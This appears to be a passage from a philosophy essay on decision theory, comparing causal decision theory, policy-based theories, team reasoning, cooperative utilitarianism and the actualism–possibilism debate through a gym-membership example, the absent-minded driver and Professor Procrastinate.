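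Whoever is right about the driver, he is a counterexample to Barnett's argument that uncertainty about a past act makes it independent of the agent's policy. The driver doesn't know whether he has already passed an intersection, but whether he has depends on his policy. If he always exits, he can be sure he hasn't, and if he always continues, the chance that he has is 1/2.

The gym agent's position differs from the driver's for a reason that Piccione and Rubinstein mention at the end of their original paper. The driver can't treat "I am at the second intersection" as a state independent of his choice, because he gets there by following the instruction he is now reconsidering. On New Year's Day, the gym agent can treat "I sent the form" as such a state, as long as last year's decision didn't depend on what she does when asked to sign.

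The gym case would be more like the driver's if the gym sent her two identical cards, one in 2017 and one in 2018, and she couldn't tell which one she was holding. Suppose ticking the first preregisters her and ticking the second signs her up. A policy of ticking is worth $50 and a policy of not ticking is worth nothing. A policy-based theorist can reasonably tell her to tick, because one instruction covers both cards. In the original case she answers two different questions, and she can change one answer without changing the other.

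### Whether CDT can support the best policy

If CDT could be made to support the best policy in general, policy-based theories might be unnecessary. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far this is possible. They start from the idea that the agent in Newcomb's problem may be a simulation that the predictor is running. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real one. If she thinks the chance of this is 0.5, one-boxing is better by

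0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and CDT recommends it.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases without any actual simulations. They suppose that other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, behave in ways that depend on the agent's policy. If this dependence is differentiable, they can assign her beliefs about which of these parts she might be so that CDT never recommends departing from the policy that is best in advance. If the dependence has sudden jumps, in some cases no reasonable assignment of beliefs guarantees this.

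Even in the smooth cases, CDT may also permit other policies, some of them bad. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin whose behavior depends on hers in a complicated way. Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. CDT also permits her to always defect, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst possible policy.

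The same thing happens with the two identical cards. If the agent ticks each card with probability c, her policy is worth $(100c² − 50c). Always ticking, never ticking, and ticking with probability 1/4 are all CDT equilibria. The last is the worst possible policy, with an expected loss of $6.25. But if she expects to tick the other card with probability 1/4, ticking this one and leaving it blank have the same expected value, so she has no reason to change.

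The theorem doesn't apply directly to the original gym case, because its main setting gives the agent a single instruction for every situation, as in the driver's case. More importantly, it is about an agent who expects to follow the best policy throughout. CDT also recommends signing if the gym agent is certain that she has followed a policy of preregistering and signing, but not if her credence that she preregistered is 0.2.

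### Reasoning as a team

Under CDT, the two selves have more than one equilibrium and no way to coordinate on the better one. The economist Michael Bacharach developed his theory of team reasoning to explain how people manage to do this. In his theory, each member of a group asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the best combination of acts for the group, and does her part in it.

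His standard example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two people each choose High or Low without communicating. If both choose High, they each get a large prize, and if both choose Low, they each get a small one. Otherwise they get nothing. Choosing High seems obviously right, but Low is the best response to a partner who chooses Low, so ordinary game theory can't exclude it. A team reasoner sees that they both do better if both choose High, and so chooses High.

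If the gym agent's two selves are a team, their best combination is to preregister and sign. A team reasoner who simply does her part will therefore sign at any p, so the original objection applies to her too.

Bacharach recognized that people don't always reason as a team, and *Beyond Individual Choice*, published in 2006 after his death, includes a more cautious version called circumspect team reasoning. Each member has some chance of lapsing and doing whatever she would have done without the team. A member who hasn't lapsed looks for the set of instructions that is best for the group, given that others might lapse, and follows her own instruction.

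Suppose there is a probability w that last year's self was reasoning as part of the team, and a probability d that she would have sent the form even if she wasn't. If the team's instruction to her was to send the form, the chance that she did is

p = w + (1 − w)d

With w at 0.4 and d at 0.1, p is 0.46, so signing has an expected loss of $4 and the best instruction for this year's self is to refuse. With w at 0.6, p is 0.64, and the best instruction is to sign, for an expected gain of $14. The advice changes at w = 4/9. In effect, this is the reliability r adjusted for the chance that last year's self wasn't following the policy.

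The theory is still policy-based. The agent chooses instructions for both years and follows the one for today because it belongs to the best set. She has given up only the assumption that her earlier self complied. The theory is still useful in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where the best instructions are to promise and then pay. A team reasoner pays in the city because that is her part of the plan.

Team reasoning doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, however. The psychologist isn't on the team, and if the agent never committed herself to anything, no earlier self has a part to play either. Whether she should take one box depends on whether the value of her instruction includes its effect on the prediction. Bacharach's theory leaves this open, so a one-boxer would have to combine it with something like Barnett's causal graph.

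### Whiff and Poof

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) contains another theory about what to do when one's partners may not cooperate. In Regan's example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button to push. The numbers are units of value for everyone concerned.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Act utilitarianism tells each person to perform the act with the best consequences. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes his button, both have satisfied it, because each has done the best he could given what the other did. Yet they have produced 6 units when they could have produced 10. A rule that told everyone to push would avoid this, but it would be a bad rule for Whiff if Poof wasn't going to push, because Whiff's pushing would then produce nothing.

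Regan wants a theory that is adaptable, meaning that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proposes cooperative utilitarianism, under which each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate, work out how the rest will behave, and then do his part in the best plan for the cooperators. Whiff and Poof therefore both push if they are both cooperators, but Whiff doesn't push if Poof is a non-cooperator who won't push.

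Adaptability is a useful test in the gym case because it rules out both possible mistakes. If both selves satisfy a theory, but the earlier self doesn't preregister and this year's self refuses to sign, they miss a $50 gain they could have had together. If only this year's self satisfies a theory, and it requires her to sign regardless, she loses $50 when she could have lost nothing. Under an adaptable theory, she signs if the form is in the gym's files and refuses if it isn't.

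She doesn't know which is the case, but the basic form of Regan's theory depends on how the non-cooperators actually behave. The natural extension is to weigh the possibilities. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability q, pushing has an expected value of 10q and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − q), so he should push when q is above 0.375. For the gym agent, the same calculation gives the familiar threshold of 0.5.

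However, this answer keeps little of the policy-based approach. Whiff and Poof can look for each other and agree on a plan before either acts, but this year's self can't come to an agreement with last year's, who either sent the form or didn't. That leaves today's self as the only cooperator, and the best plan for a group of one is the act with the highest expected value. In the gym case, Regan's theory therefore gives the same advice as CDT for the same reason. It doesn't recommend taking one box either, since the psychologist has already made the prediction and the agent has nobody to cooperate with.

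### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar case in which the unreliable partner is the agent's own future self. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who has been invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he can do is accept and write the review, which only his own habits would prevent. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining and letting somebody less qualified do it.

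Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline. They are actualists, who hold that whether he ought to accept depends on what he would actually do afterwards. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he can take. They complain that actualism lets him use his laziness as an excuse. Actualists answer that following the possibilist's advice to accept will lead to the worst outcome.

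Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If he would write the review with probability w after accepting, an actualist who allows for uncertainty would have him accept only when 10w is above 6, or w is above 0.6. A possibilist would have him accept whatever w is.

The possibilist's advice sounds a lot like telling the gym agent to sign whatever the value of p. Both recommend one part of an ideal course of action to a person who may not do the other part. Many philosophers hold possibilism, and if it is a respectable view, perhaps the verdict that she should sign is more respectable than it looks.

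The resemblance is misleading because possibilists rank only the courses of action that are still open. Fred Feldman, who defended a version of the view in *Doing the Best We Can* the same year, holds that at any time a person ought to do what he does in the best possible worlds he can still bring about. These worlds all share his actual past. When the professor opens his invitation, he can still bring about a world in which he writes the review. Once the editor has given the book to somebody else, the professor no longer can, and no possibilist would tell him to cancel a holiday to write it.

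On New Year's Day, the deadline for the form has passed. If the agent missed it, she can pay $600 or keep her money, but she can't get the discount, so a possibilist would tell her to refuse. If she did send the form, he would tell her to sign. Since she doesn't know which outcomes are open to her, he needs a rule for uncertainty, and if he uses expected value, she should sign only when p is at least 0.5. He can say this without giving up his view of the professor, whose failure would still be in the future.

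The usual principle about sticking to plans has the same limit. Schwarz's version in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* is that if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is choosable at any later point after the agent has carried out the earlier parts. This would permit an agent who sent the form to sign, but it doesn't apply to one who didn't send it. Schwarz doubts even this version, because he sees no reason to expect stable attitudes towards a plan that may be irrational to carry out.

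A policy-based theorist could try to combine possibilism with Barnett's account of control. If the agent can choose to have been the kind of person who sends in forms, then perhaps a world in which she sent in the form is still open to her, and the possibilist should tell her to bring it about by signing. But possibilism provides no reason to accept that account of control. The theorist would still have to show that whether the agent sent in the form last year depends on what the agent decides now, and a theorist who could show that wouldn't need possibilism.
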